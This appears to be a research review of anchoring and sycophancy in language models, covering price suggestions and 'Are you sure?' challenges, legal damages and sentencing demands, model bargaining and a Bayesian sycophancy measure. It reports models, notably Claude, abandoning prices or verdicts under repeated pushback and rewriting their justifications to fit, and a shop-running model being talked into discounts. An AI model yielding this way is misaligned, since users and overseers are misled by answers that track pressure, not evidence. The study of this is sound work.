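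| McKinsey | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Another language model | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Claude gave a $52 suggestion two to three times as much weight when it came from McKinsey as when it came from an intern, and GPT gave a $47 suggestion more than ten times as much. But McKinsey had clearly more weight than an unattributed "previous analysis" only at the two low prices, and had about the same or less at the other three. In this experiment, a famous name added little weight to a number that already sounded like the result of some work, while attributing the number to a junior source or another language model usually reduced its weight. Bajaj and Tiganj likewise found, on yes/no questions, that models follow human experts more than they follow other models.

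The paper describes GPT as a model for which the source matters most when the suggested price matches its own. The paper's tables don't quite support this. At $58, the matching price, the shifts for the seven sources differ by up to $4.65, less than the $6.94 at $47 and the $8.34 at $90. The source mattered less only at $70, where every source raised the price by about $11.

The individual answers may explain why $70 is different. When McKinsey suggested it, GPT's answers averaged $68.04 with a standard deviation of $0.80, and only 1.0% of them were exactly $70. Nearly all of them must have been at or very near $68. GPT seems more likely to give prices that end in 8 (its most common neutral answer was $58), so a suggestion of $70 from anyone moves its answer to $68, and a better source doesn't move it any further. This also explains how GPT could have an adoption rate close to zero and a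 weight close to 1.

### When someone suggests the model's own price

When McKinsey endorsed $65, Claude's usual price, the share of answers at exactly $65 roughly doubled, from 33.0% to 68.3%, and the spread of answers narrowed. The share rose to 60.0% when the endorsement came from "a previous analysis" and to 45.7% when it came from a manager. When it came from an intern, the share fell to 24.0% and the standard deviation rose to $5.51. The average shows almost none of these changes because it stayed between $63.67 and $64.79 for all seven sources.

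A manager's suggestion of $58 had the strongest effect of this kind on GPT, raising the share of $58 answers from 59.3% to 82.3%. The same suggestion from an intern lowered the share to 46.3% and raised the average answer to $63.04. The other answers must then have averaged about $67, so GPT often went roughly $10 above the intern's price. GPT may have taken a junior employee's figure as a sign of underpricing, but the paper does not test this.

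Neither model had received any new facts about T-shirts, so the narrower spread is a problem for any confidence measure based on repeated answers.

### A challenge after the first answer

In the second design, the model first priced the shirt without any suggestion. The next message read, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then "In fact," followed by the same sentence about the source and the price. If the model did not give exactly the suggested price, up to four more messages repeated the suggestion, each with the words "As I mentioned before". The researchers used only conversations in which the first answer differed from the suggested price.

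| Model and suggested price | Shift, suggestion before first answer | Shift after one challenge | Adoption after one challenge | Adoption after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $10 | −$0.91 | −$0.13 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude, $30 | −$4.35 | −$29.38 | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude, $78 | +$6.41 | +$14.02 | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude, $100 | +$5.40 | +$26.90 | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude, $160 | +$5.20 | +$15.80 | 12.6% | 83.4% |
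| GPT, $26 | −$8.30 | −$0.19 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT, $70 | +$11.42 | +$3.85 | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT, $90 | +$17.76 | +$1.77 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT, $160 | +$12.74 | +$0.73 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A suggestion of $100 before Claude's first answer raised its average price by about $5, and Claude almost never gave a price of $100. But after one challenge, Claude gave exactly $100 in nearly two thirds of conversations.

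Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models substantially more than the same suggestion given first, but their appendix shows the reverse for GPT's average price. A suggestion of $90 raised that price by $17.76 when it came first and by $1.77 when it came as a challenge. The conclusion holds for GPT only when measured by exact matches, and then mainly for suggestions near GPT's own price. For a suggestion of $70, the adoption rate, which counts exact matches, was 7.0% when the suggestion came first and 32.1% when it came as a challenge, but the share of answers within $2 of the suggestion fell from 85% to about 36%.

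Both changes make sense if a challenge turns a gradual adjustment into a choice between two numbers. After one challenge with $70, GPT's replies averaged $60.82, and 32.1% of them were exactly $70. The remaining replies must have averaged

(60.82 − 0.321 × 70) / 0.679 ≈ $56.5,

which is very close to GPT's neutral average of $56.97. A third of the replies switched completely and the others, on average, did not move.

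The paper reports a split into two clusters only for Claude, and the same arithmetic suggests that this description fits the replies to the $160 suggestion better than those to the $100 suggestion. The replies that did not adopt $160 averaged about $68, fairly close to Claude's starting estimate. Those that did not adopt $100 averaged about $74, so a good number of them must have moved part of the way toward $100.

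*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing tendencies that could produce such a split. The tested models grew more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, which made them reluctant to change it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted the answer, compared with advice that supported it. A model with both tendencies might keep its price or abandon it, depending on which tendency is stronger in a given conversation. The experiments did not involve prices, so this is only a possible explanation.

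### Five repetitions

Between the first and the fifth challenge, Claude's adoption rate rose from 63.6% to 99.3% at $100 and from 12.6% to 83.4% at $160. Repeating a suggestion adds almost no information, so these increases are hard to justify as learning. GPT's rate rose much less at the comparable price of $90, from 0.8% to 10.7%.

The experiment has no control in which the user simply asks for the price five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changes its answer without an objection, so this would be a serious gap if the experiment counted any change of answer. It matters less here because none of Claude's 1,000 neutral answers was $100, and random variation would not bring nearly every conversation to that exact figure. The last column of the table slightly overstates the effect of persistence. Each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave the suggested price, so the experiment could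 not detect a later change back.

Repeating the challenge also changed the ranking of the sources. After one challenge at $160, Claude had adopted McKinsey's price in 16.9% of conversations and the intern's in 2.5%. After five, it had adopted McKinsey's in about 67%, the intern's in about 76% and the unnamed consulting firm's in about 96%. At $100, another language model's suggestion had little influence before the first answer, but after a single challenge Claude adopted it in 78.8% of conversations, about as often as McKinsey's and far more often than the manager's (50.2%). The credibility of the source therefore does not fully explain Claude's answers after it was challenged.

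GPT's results were closer to the expected order. After one challenge at $70, it adopted McKinsey's suggested price 67.0% of the time, a manager's 37.0% of the time and an intern's 15.2% of the time.

### New reasons for a new price

When Claude changed its price, it also changed its reasons. In one conversation, it first recommended launching a shirt at $48, as a competitive price for a premium basic. After the user asked whether it was sure and mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended $160. Without mentioning the intern, it now placed the shirt in the luxury band, cited a gross margin of 92.5%, and warned that $48 "risks commoditizing a genuinely differentiated product".

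The margin is correct, since (160 − 12) / 160 = 0.925. But Claude also wrote that less than a fifth of a sale would cover the cost of winning a customer. At a profit of $148 per shirt, that is true if the cost is $25 but false if it is $40. A manager who read only the final answer would see a coherent case for $160 and would not know that, one message earlier, the same facts had supported a price less than a third as high.

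Cohen and Hage-Youssef required every reply to include a confidence score from 0 to 100, which gave them the data to test whether Claude's stated confidence fell when it revised its answer. Their conclusion refers to "equal confidence" in the revised answer, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports any of the scores, so it is unclear whether Claude's stated confidence changed.

### Why $10 failed and $160 succeeded

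Claude resisted a price of $10 much more than one of $160. After up to five challenges, it had adopted $10 in 13.0% of conversations and $160 in 83.4%. The authors call the two prices equally indefensible and treat the gap as an asymmetry in Claude's behaviour.

There may be a simpler explanation in the brief. One subtraction shows that a price of $10 loses $2 on every shirt before advertising. A price of $160 easily meets the margin target and falls within the brief's luxury band of $100–180. It conflicts with the plan to sell the shirt as a premium basic, but a strategist could dispute that plan, as Claude did. The $1,000 suggestion can't be defended this way, and neither model adopted it, even after five challenges.

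This agrees with *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which examines when eight models yield to users and finds that one of the main factors is how much effort it takes to check the user's claim. The models almost never gave up well-established facts (1.3% of the time), but they endorsed the user's position on personal choices in 77.0% of conversations. A price involves both, since "below cost" is a fact, while "premium or luxury" is closer to a choice.

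### The number or the doubt

Each challenge in the price experiment both questioned the model's answer and supplied another one, so the early and late suggestions differed in more than timing. The early wording was polite and neutral ("Please also note"), while the late wording implied a mistake ("Are you sure" and "In fact"). The early suggestion also came before a list of instructions to consider costs, competitors and customers, which the follow-up messages did not repeat.

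*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two parts of a challenge, the expression of doubt and the proposed answer, using small open models and short factual questions. On 81 questions that one model still got wrong after the user had asked again, further asking corrected only two answers, while stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer also turned many correct answers into errors. Telling the model only that it was wrong made its answers less stable without moving them in any particular direction. By analogy, "Are you sure?" alone might scatter Claude's prices, and the restated $100 would gather them at one value.

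But the doubt may matter more for some models than for others. Huang and Zhang tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on moral judgments. A mild objection that offered no alternative made it change its verdict 21.7 percentage points more often, the largest effect among the models they compared on this measure. A fairly confident statement of the opposite view added 13.1 points. For GPT-5 mini, an older relative of GPT-5.4 Mini, the objection added 4.7 points and the stated view 38.1. Across models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. Similarly, in the price experiment, Claude moved more when challenged and GPT moved more when it simply read a suggestion. Repeating the price experiment with a bare "Are you sure?" and with a late but polite suggestion would show how closely the two results match.

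The timing of pressure can matter even when no one suggests a number. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire that measures their discount rate k. A higher k means a stronger preference for a smaller sum now over a larger one later. Wording that put the model under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it came after the model had already completed the questionnaire once. The paper attributes this difference to models treating a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, Claude's response to "Are you sure?" could partly reflect a reasonable guess about why the user is asking.

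### Less information in the brief

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also repeated the first design with two less informative briefs. One replaced exact figures with ranges, such as a unit cost of $9–15. The other left out the margin target and the advertising cost. They tested only the three suggested prices closest to each model's usual answer.

The neutral estimates barely changed. Claude averaged $62.09 with the vague brief and $65.87 with the shortened one, and GPT averaged $57.18 and $56.38, respectively. Claude adopted suggestions both below and above its usual price more often with the two weaker briefs. Its adoption rate for the $52 suggestion rose from 23.2% to 33.9% with the vague brief and to 28.1% with the shortened one. Its rate for the $78 suggestion rose from 14.8% to 16.8% and 27.2%, respectively.

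The paper describes the effect on GPT as small, which is true of exact adoption. But at $47, GPT's weight on the suggestion rose from 0.45 to about 0.65 with both weaker briefs. At $70 it fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.82 and 0.86. Claude's weight rose a little at both prices, from about 0.45 to about 0.5.

A good forecaster would give a suggestion more weight when they know less, so these increases are not in themselves a fault. They are modest, probably because both weaker briefs kept the three price bands. The bands give more information about what a T-shirt should cost than the margin target does, so removing them would make a harder test.

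### What one T-shirt can establish

With 300 runs per combination, the averages are precise to within about a dollar, but only for one brief about one product. More runs of that brief could not show whether the weights would be similar for a house, an hour of legal work or a shirt in another price band. GPT's apparent tendency to choose prices ending in 8 shows how much the results can depend on the details of a particular case.

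The choice of models is a second limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini are small models, and they differ from each other in almost every result that involves a challenge. The researchers also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the first design, but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and partly incoherent. They report that Gemini showed little or no systematic response to the suggested price or its source, but they give no figures. Excluding incoherent answers is reasonable, but it removed the one model that did not show the effect.

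Finally, the shirt was not on sale, so no one knows whether $63.71 would have earned more than $78. If McKinsey's hypothetical consultants know the market, Claude's weight of about 0.6 on their figure might be too low. The clearest evidence of distortion comes from two inconsistencies that the right price could not explain, whatever it was. Claude refused $160 on the first request but adopted it on the fifth, and the price it chose depended on whether the same sentence came before or after its first answer.

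### Bargaining between models

Negotiators are expected to make concessions, and the side suggesting a price profits from them. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain with each other over 161 items from an online marketplace. Each side had its own target price. In one condition, the researchers prompted the seller to open with a price above its target, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

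The researchers measured the outcome for the buyer as

utility = (buyer's maximum − agreed price) / (buyer's maximum − buyer's target),

where 1 means that the buyer got its target price and a negative number means that it paid more than its maximum. They set the maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, and didn't tell the models. In one example, an apartment had targets of $1,530 and $2,550, which gives a maximum of $2,244. An ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, a utility of 0.13 for the buyer. A seller with the tactic opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, a utility of −0.29.

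On average, the tactic reduced the buyer's utility by 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Qwen2.5, 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for Llama 3. This means the agreed price rose by 26% to 44% of the gap between the two targets. Warning the buyer recovered only part of the loss, from about a sixth for GPT-4o to about half for Qwen2.5. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o conversations that the researchers read closely, the buyer paid more and reported higher satisfaction.

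Reasoning helped, but not in every case. QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 to the tactic, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, and lost nothing on average when it was given a warning. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but with one it did clearly better.

A high opening price can raise the final price without changing anyone's estimate of what the item is worth. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a correlation of 0.716 between opening and final prices, and also found that models tend to split the difference between the last two offers. Suppose that they did this exactly. The offers would converge on

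(seller's opening price + 2 × buyer's first reply) / 3.

The bargaining rule alone gives the seller's opening price a weight of one third in the final price, so opening $30 higher would raise the final price by $10 if the buyer's reply stayed the same. Takenami and colleagues' instruction may also have made the seller tougher throughout the conversation, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the opening price.

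Later work on bargaining also found that opening offers matter. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers got lower prices when they made the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.911 between the quantity a buyer first proposed in a supply contract and the quantity in the final agreement, although buyers who privately wanted more would have both proposed and agreed to larger quantities.

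People can also talk a model into changing its prices. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop for its employees, who persuaded it to issue discount codes, reduce prices it had already quoted, and give away some items, including a tungsten cube. These customers were asking for a favour and didn't need to claim that the lower price was correct.

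## Damages and sentences after a party's demand

The T-shirt brief contained a production cost and the prices of competing shirts, but no comparable figures exist for pain and suffering. Two jurors may agree that an injury was moderately painful and still disagree widely about the damages, because no rule converts pain into dollars. The European Court of Human Rights, which can order a state to pay for suffering and humiliation, assesses the amount "on an equitable basis" and has no published formula.

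The first figure a court hears often comes from a party with an interest in the outcome, such as a plaintiff's lawyer asking for a sum or a prosecutor asking for a number of years. The defence then replies, sometimes with its own number. A demand is hard to interpret as evidence because the lawyer knows the case well but has good reason to exaggerate. It can also have legal force. At the European Court, for example, a claim can in practice cap the award. A judge who moves towards a demand may therefore be following the rules, learning from the lawyer, or making the same mistake as someone whose estimate shifts towards a random number from a wheel of fortune.

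### What demands do to people

*The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (Chapman and Bornstein, 1996) found that larger demands led to larger awards in simulated civil cases with undergraduates as jurors. Some lawyers doubt that this holds for outlandish demands, which they worry could destroy the plaintiff's credibility and lose the whole case, as *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) describes. Defendants can propose a much lower sum, but the jury might take this as an admission of liability, so some leave the plaintiff's figure unanswered. Campbell and colleagues designed a mock malpractice trial with six sets of damages arguments to compare such strategies.

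A high demand may hurt the plaintiff's credibility, so an experiment on demands has to record both whether the plaintiff wins and the size of the award. Suppose a higher demand raises the average award after a win from $80,000 to $200,000 but lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 40%. The plaintiff's expected award still rises, from $48,000 to $80,000.

Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarizes a review of legal experiments. The review found that absurdly high demands lose some of their influence, as the $1,000 T-shirt price did, but still raise awards. Low figures can also reduce awards. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a second-hand account, mentions an experiment in which the defendant filed an absurd motion to dismiss, arguing that the case was worth less than the required minimum of $75,000. Judges who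 read the motion awarded 29% less.

The best-known experiments gave legal professionals a sentencing demand they had no reason to respect. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used a demand from an irrelevant source in one study and told participants in another that the demand was random. In a third, participants threw dice to set the demand. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) compare the dice results with a model's in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. The average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice showed 3 and 7.81 months when they showed 9. The anchoring index is therefore 2.53 / 6, or about 0.42, slightly more than the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. Experience as a judge or lawyer did not reduce the effect. In a fourth study, arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand, which may explain the effect.

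Participants in many of these experiments first had to say whether the demand was too high or too low. No real judge has to do that, and in one earlier study by Englich the effect disappeared without this question. They also heard only one number, whereas a judge usually hears two. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, corrected both problems. They gave 475 German law students the file of a man who had found his partner kissing someone in a bar and killed the other man with a blow from a bottle. The file included witness statements, the relevant laws and two closing speeches, each with a demand. There were three pairs of demands:

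| Prosecution | Defence | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 90 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 114 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 90 months |

Each pair of demands appeared in both orders. Both demands affected the sentence, and their order made no difference. This did not support some scholars' suspicion that the first number has the most influence, which would put the defence at a disadvantage under the usual order of speeches.

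The individual sentences fit best with some students having followed the prosecution and others the defence. If everyone had compromised between the two demands, the average could have been the same, but the sentences would have been closer together. Claude's T-shirt prices split in a similar way after a challenge.

Imhoff and Nickolaus also concede that moving towards a lawyer's demand may be a rational use of evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of human and automated judicial decisions, cites signs of anchoring in sentencing by real courts, but prosecutors presumably ask for harsher sentences in worse cases, so judges may be responding to the severity of the case rather than to the demand.

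### What models award when nobody names a figure

A party's demand affects a model's estimate more when the model is poor at estimating the right amount without it. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) measured how well models estimate awards on their own. They collected 14,575 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and extracted the total award for non-pecuniary damage, which covers suffering and other intangible harm. The models received the facts, the violated articles, the country, the year and some economic data, but not the applicants' claims, the government's reply or the Court's reasoning about compensation.

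The researchers trained the conventional methods on older judgments and tested all the methods on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. The main measure was the average absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the award in either direction.

| Method | Average error | Median error | Average error when the award was zero | Average error when the award was above €50,000 |
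|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, a decision-tree method using case features | €9,881 | €2,315 | €3,089 | €125,816 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to reason in steps | €10,782 | €4,500 | €6,597 | €113,482 |
| Always guessing the median of the training cases | €11,006 | €3,200 | – | – |
| MiniMax-M2.7, an agent with legal reference tools | €16,571 | €5,000 | €21,977 | €102,854 |

Qwen3.5-9B was the best of the prompted language models, but it beat the constant guess by only 2%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 had an average error of €16,266 with the reasoning prompt and €25,438 without it.

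The average errors depend heavily on a few cases. The 118 test judgments (4.1%) that awarded more than €50,000 account for about €5,100 of CatBoost's average error of €9,881. The median error is a better guide to an ordinary case, and Qwen's was worse than the median error from giving the same answer every time.

About a third of the test cases ended in no award, but the prompted models rarely predicted this. Pu and colleagues used an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the zero awards and is usually right when it predicts one. Answering zero in every case would score 0.495, while GPT-5.4 with the reasoning prompt scored 0.019. The researchers point out that the reasons for a zero award are often in the sections they withheld, so a perfect score wasn't possible. Still, a model that almost never answers zero has a strong default towards awarding something.

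The most extreme errors came in cases with many applicants. In one case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, exactly €5,000 each, while the recorded award was €12,500. In another, with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million, while the recorded award was €7,500. The model treated the award as a sum of individual payments, but the Court often sets one amount for the whole case. I would not put much weight on these two examples alone, because the recorded awards come to €139 and €38 per applicant, and the researchers warn that their data is more likely to contain errors in such cases.

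Pu and colleagues also ran two agents with the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation added. The average error fell by about half, from €16,571 to €8,819 for MiniMax and from €18,220 to €8,810 for Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers suggest that claimed amounts can act as anchors, but they added the claims and the reasoning together, so the run does not isolate the effect of the claims. Most of the gain probably came from zero awards, which both agents identified almost perfectly with the extra text. In the original run, zero awards made up 32.9% of the cases and MiniMax missed them by €21,977 on average, which contributed about €7,200 to its overall error. Eliminating those misses would explain all but roughly €500 of MiniMax's improvement. The claims may still have pulled the other estimates toward the amounts claimed without making them more accurate.

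Awards from earlier cases did not reliably reduce the error either. Adding up to five similar judgments to the reasoning prompt lowered it for GPT-OSS-20B but raised it for the other three models.

Repeated answers to a single case can also vary widely. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models how much a company should pay employees for discrimination, with no figure in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking's from $8 million to $35 million. All five models awarded more when the company was prestigious, by a factor of 1.57 to 3.02, with Gemini the highest. However, each model answered each prompt only ten times, and the $325 million award makes up over 40% of Gemini's total for the prestigious company. Without it, Gemini's ratio would be about 1.9, close to the others.

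### Persuasion measured in verdicts

Most experiments on persuading legal models record who wins rather than an amount. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases, each time reading one argument per side, written by two different models.

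Since every advocate argued for either side at random, the merits of the cases should cancel out, and a judge that ignored the advocates' skill would let each win half the time. The researchers defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / (2 × number of trials).

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50 / 200 = 0.25. For the pairings with the largest effect, p ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 across the judges, so the more persuasive advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. Some of this effect is desirable, because a judge should prefer the better argument. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case helped them only slightly, so it is unclear how much of their success came from legal substance and how much from style.

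A model can also score low on persuadability because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones. This seems to be true of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had the lowest overall score but changed the winner in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable judge, changed the winner in 11%.

In another test, the models decided each case without arguments, then read an argument for the losing side only. They read it either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to their own verdict.

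| Model | Changed verdict, fresh prompt | Changed verdict, reply to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |

Claude and GPT differed in the same way in the T-shirt experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy and argue that presenting a model with two opposing parties largely neutralizes it, because there is no single user to agree with. If this also holds for amounts, a defendant's counter-figure might keep the plaintiff's demand from distorting a model's estimate, or it might add a second anchor.

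Sympathy for a party may also influence a model's decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, and a precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent supported reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges responded to the defendant's character but not significantly to the precedent. When the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time and the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

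But verdicts, like flip counts, can hide influence. When precedent favored conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, so any effect of sympathy would hardly have shown in the verdicts. The result may also depend on the task. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested models as jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them.

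### Guilt ratings and sentence lengths

Whether a model looks harsher or more lenient than people can depend on whether a study measures its numeric estimates or its verdicts. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025), three models judged sexual assault cases that human mock jurors had already judged. The models put the probability of guilt at 63.56 out of 100 on average, compared with 58.82 for the humans, but returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans. The models apparently required more certainty to convict.

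In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of guilt from 1 to 10 rather than sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and whether the model had to rate guilt after the first block as well as after both. They compared the results with those of Polish lawyers, judges and lay people.

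| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |

The evidence presented last had more influence, and asking for an early rating strengthened this effect in all three groups. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 much less so. The early rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating in both orders. Since the evidence was identical, none of these changes has a legal justification. These results concern evidence, though, and the law students' sentences show that an order effect for evidence need not extend to demands.

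Most published findings on sentencing concern consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy.

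That second comparison favours any method that gives middling answers. If five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, they are on average 2.4 years from their mean of 6. A model that always answers 7 is only one year from that mean, even if it ignores the facts. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, offers somewhat better evidence that models use the facts, because the models' sentences correlated strongly with those of real courts. However, the correlation would be just as strong if the models had made every sentence twice as long.

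A model can give nearly the same sentence each time it reads a case file and still give a different one when an irrelevant detail in the file changes. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) converted penalties under Chinese law into months, counting life imprisonment as 400, and tested whether labels attached to a case were associated with the length of the sentence. Of 25 labels concerning the substance of the case, it classed 9 as sources of bias for the model GLM 4 and 17 for Phi 4.

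### Dice and a decision model

The closest thing to a test of sentencing demands on a model is a version of the dice experiment. Imperatrice and colleagues ran it on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The prompt included the words "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was" and a number from 2 to 12, followed by a shoplifting case. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers took the probability-weighted average. They collected 500 responses for each dice total.

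The average sentence was 6.248 months after a 3 and 6.550 months after a 9. The difference of 0.302 months is far too large to be due to chance, but it gives an anchoring index of only 0.05, about an eighth of the human figure. Over the full range, from 2 to 12, the average sentence rose by 0.473 months, which again gives an index of about 0.05. Sentences fell slightly between 2 and 4 before they began to rise.

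The two experiments don't establish that Jev resists demands better than judges do, because only the human one tested a demand. The legal experts' dice determined a sentencing demand, whereas Jev's dice produced a number with no connection to the case. The answer scale also matters because a model with no preference among the answers would average 6 months, the middle of the scale, and Jev's averages were never far from that. Jev's confidence never exceeded 17.6%, and at a dice sum of 12 it was 0.8%, which means its probabilities were spread almost evenly across the answers.

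Reusing famous experiments to test models can be misleading. In the same paper, Jev answered a classic probability puzzle correctly in all 500 runs but answered an adapted version that depends on the same rule incorrectly in all 500.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a plaintiff's demand or a prosecutor's recommendation, held the case fixed, and recorded the damages or sentence a model gives. Existing work suggests how to design such an experiment.

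The cases should be new or substantially altered, so that models cannot recognize them. For each case, researchers would first run the facts alone many times to get a neutral estimate and its spread. They would then choose a figure X, such as half, twice or ten times the neutral median, and add it in different roles:

| Addition to the facts | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| X as the result of a dice throw or a lottery draw | the pull of the number alone, against the neutral estimate |
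| X as the claimant's demand | the added effect of a party's request, against the dice |
| X as the view of an independent assessor | how far the model discounts a party's interest, against the demand |
| X as the demand, with a lower figure from the defendant, in both orders | whether a counter-figure helps, and whether the last word counts |

The model should state whether the defendant is liable and, separately, name an award of any amount, including zero. Researchers could then use the awards to calculate how much weight the model gives the demand, and check whether an extreme demand makes the model less likely to find the defendant liable. They would also need the individual answers from the last condition. Awards halfway between the two parties' figures would mean the model was compromising, while two clusters would mean it was picking a side, as the law students seem to have done.

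It is harder to say how much weight a model should give a demand. The European Court's records could help, because they contain both claims and awards. If, among otherwise similar cases, a claim €10,000 higher goes with an award €1,000 higher, a weight of about 0.1 would fit the Court's practice and a weight of 0.4 would be too high. But the judges read the claims before they set the awards, so the claims may have anchored them. If so, a model that matched the Court's practice would reproduce that anchoring.

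## Probabilities after a user states a belief

Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should move a probability estimate. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to separate sycophancy from reasonable learning. Its method, revised in January 2026, compares a model's final probability with the one implied by the model's other answers, so it also works for questions that have no agreed answer.

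### A model's own numbers as the standard

The researchers chose three tasks with some built-in uncertainty. In the first, models read part of a conversation and forecast how it would end, for example whether two people would strike a deal or whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors would turn into a personal attack. In the second, they judged whether an action was moral. In the third, they judged whether people would find an action socially acceptable, given a description that left out the country.

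Each question came with a piece of evidence. In the third task, this was the country. In the other two, it was a short scenario that an OpenAI model wrote and that should make the outcome more likely. In one example, Anna skipped her friend Stacy's wedding because it was too far away. The evidence in her favour is that she supports three children and can't take any more days off work.

The method needs four probabilities from each model, where X is the outcome and E is the evidence:

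- the prior, P(X), which is the probability of the outcome before the evidence
- the likelihood, P(E | X), which is how probable the evidence is if the outcome is true
- the alternative likelihood, P(E | not X), which is how probable the evidence is if the outcome is false
- the posterior, P(X | E), which is the probability of the outcome given the evidence

Bayes' rule calculates the posterior from the other three:

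P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates a 0.4 chance that two people bargaining will reach a deal. The evidence is that both are willing to compromise, and the model assigns this a likelihood of 0.6 if they reach a deal and 0.3 if they don't. Out of 100 such conversations, 40 end in a deal, and 24 of those include the willingness to compromise. Of the 60 that end without a deal, 18 include it. So 24 of the 42 conversations with this evidence end in a deal, and the posterior should be 24 / 42, or about 0.57.

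If the model outputs 0.57, its answers are coherent. If it outputs 0.8, at least one of the four numbers has to change, regardless of how the real conversation ended. The same reasoning applies to Anna and the wedding, where no later event will reveal the right answer. Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model outputs, and they make no claim about its internal states.

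### From a stranger's belief to the user's

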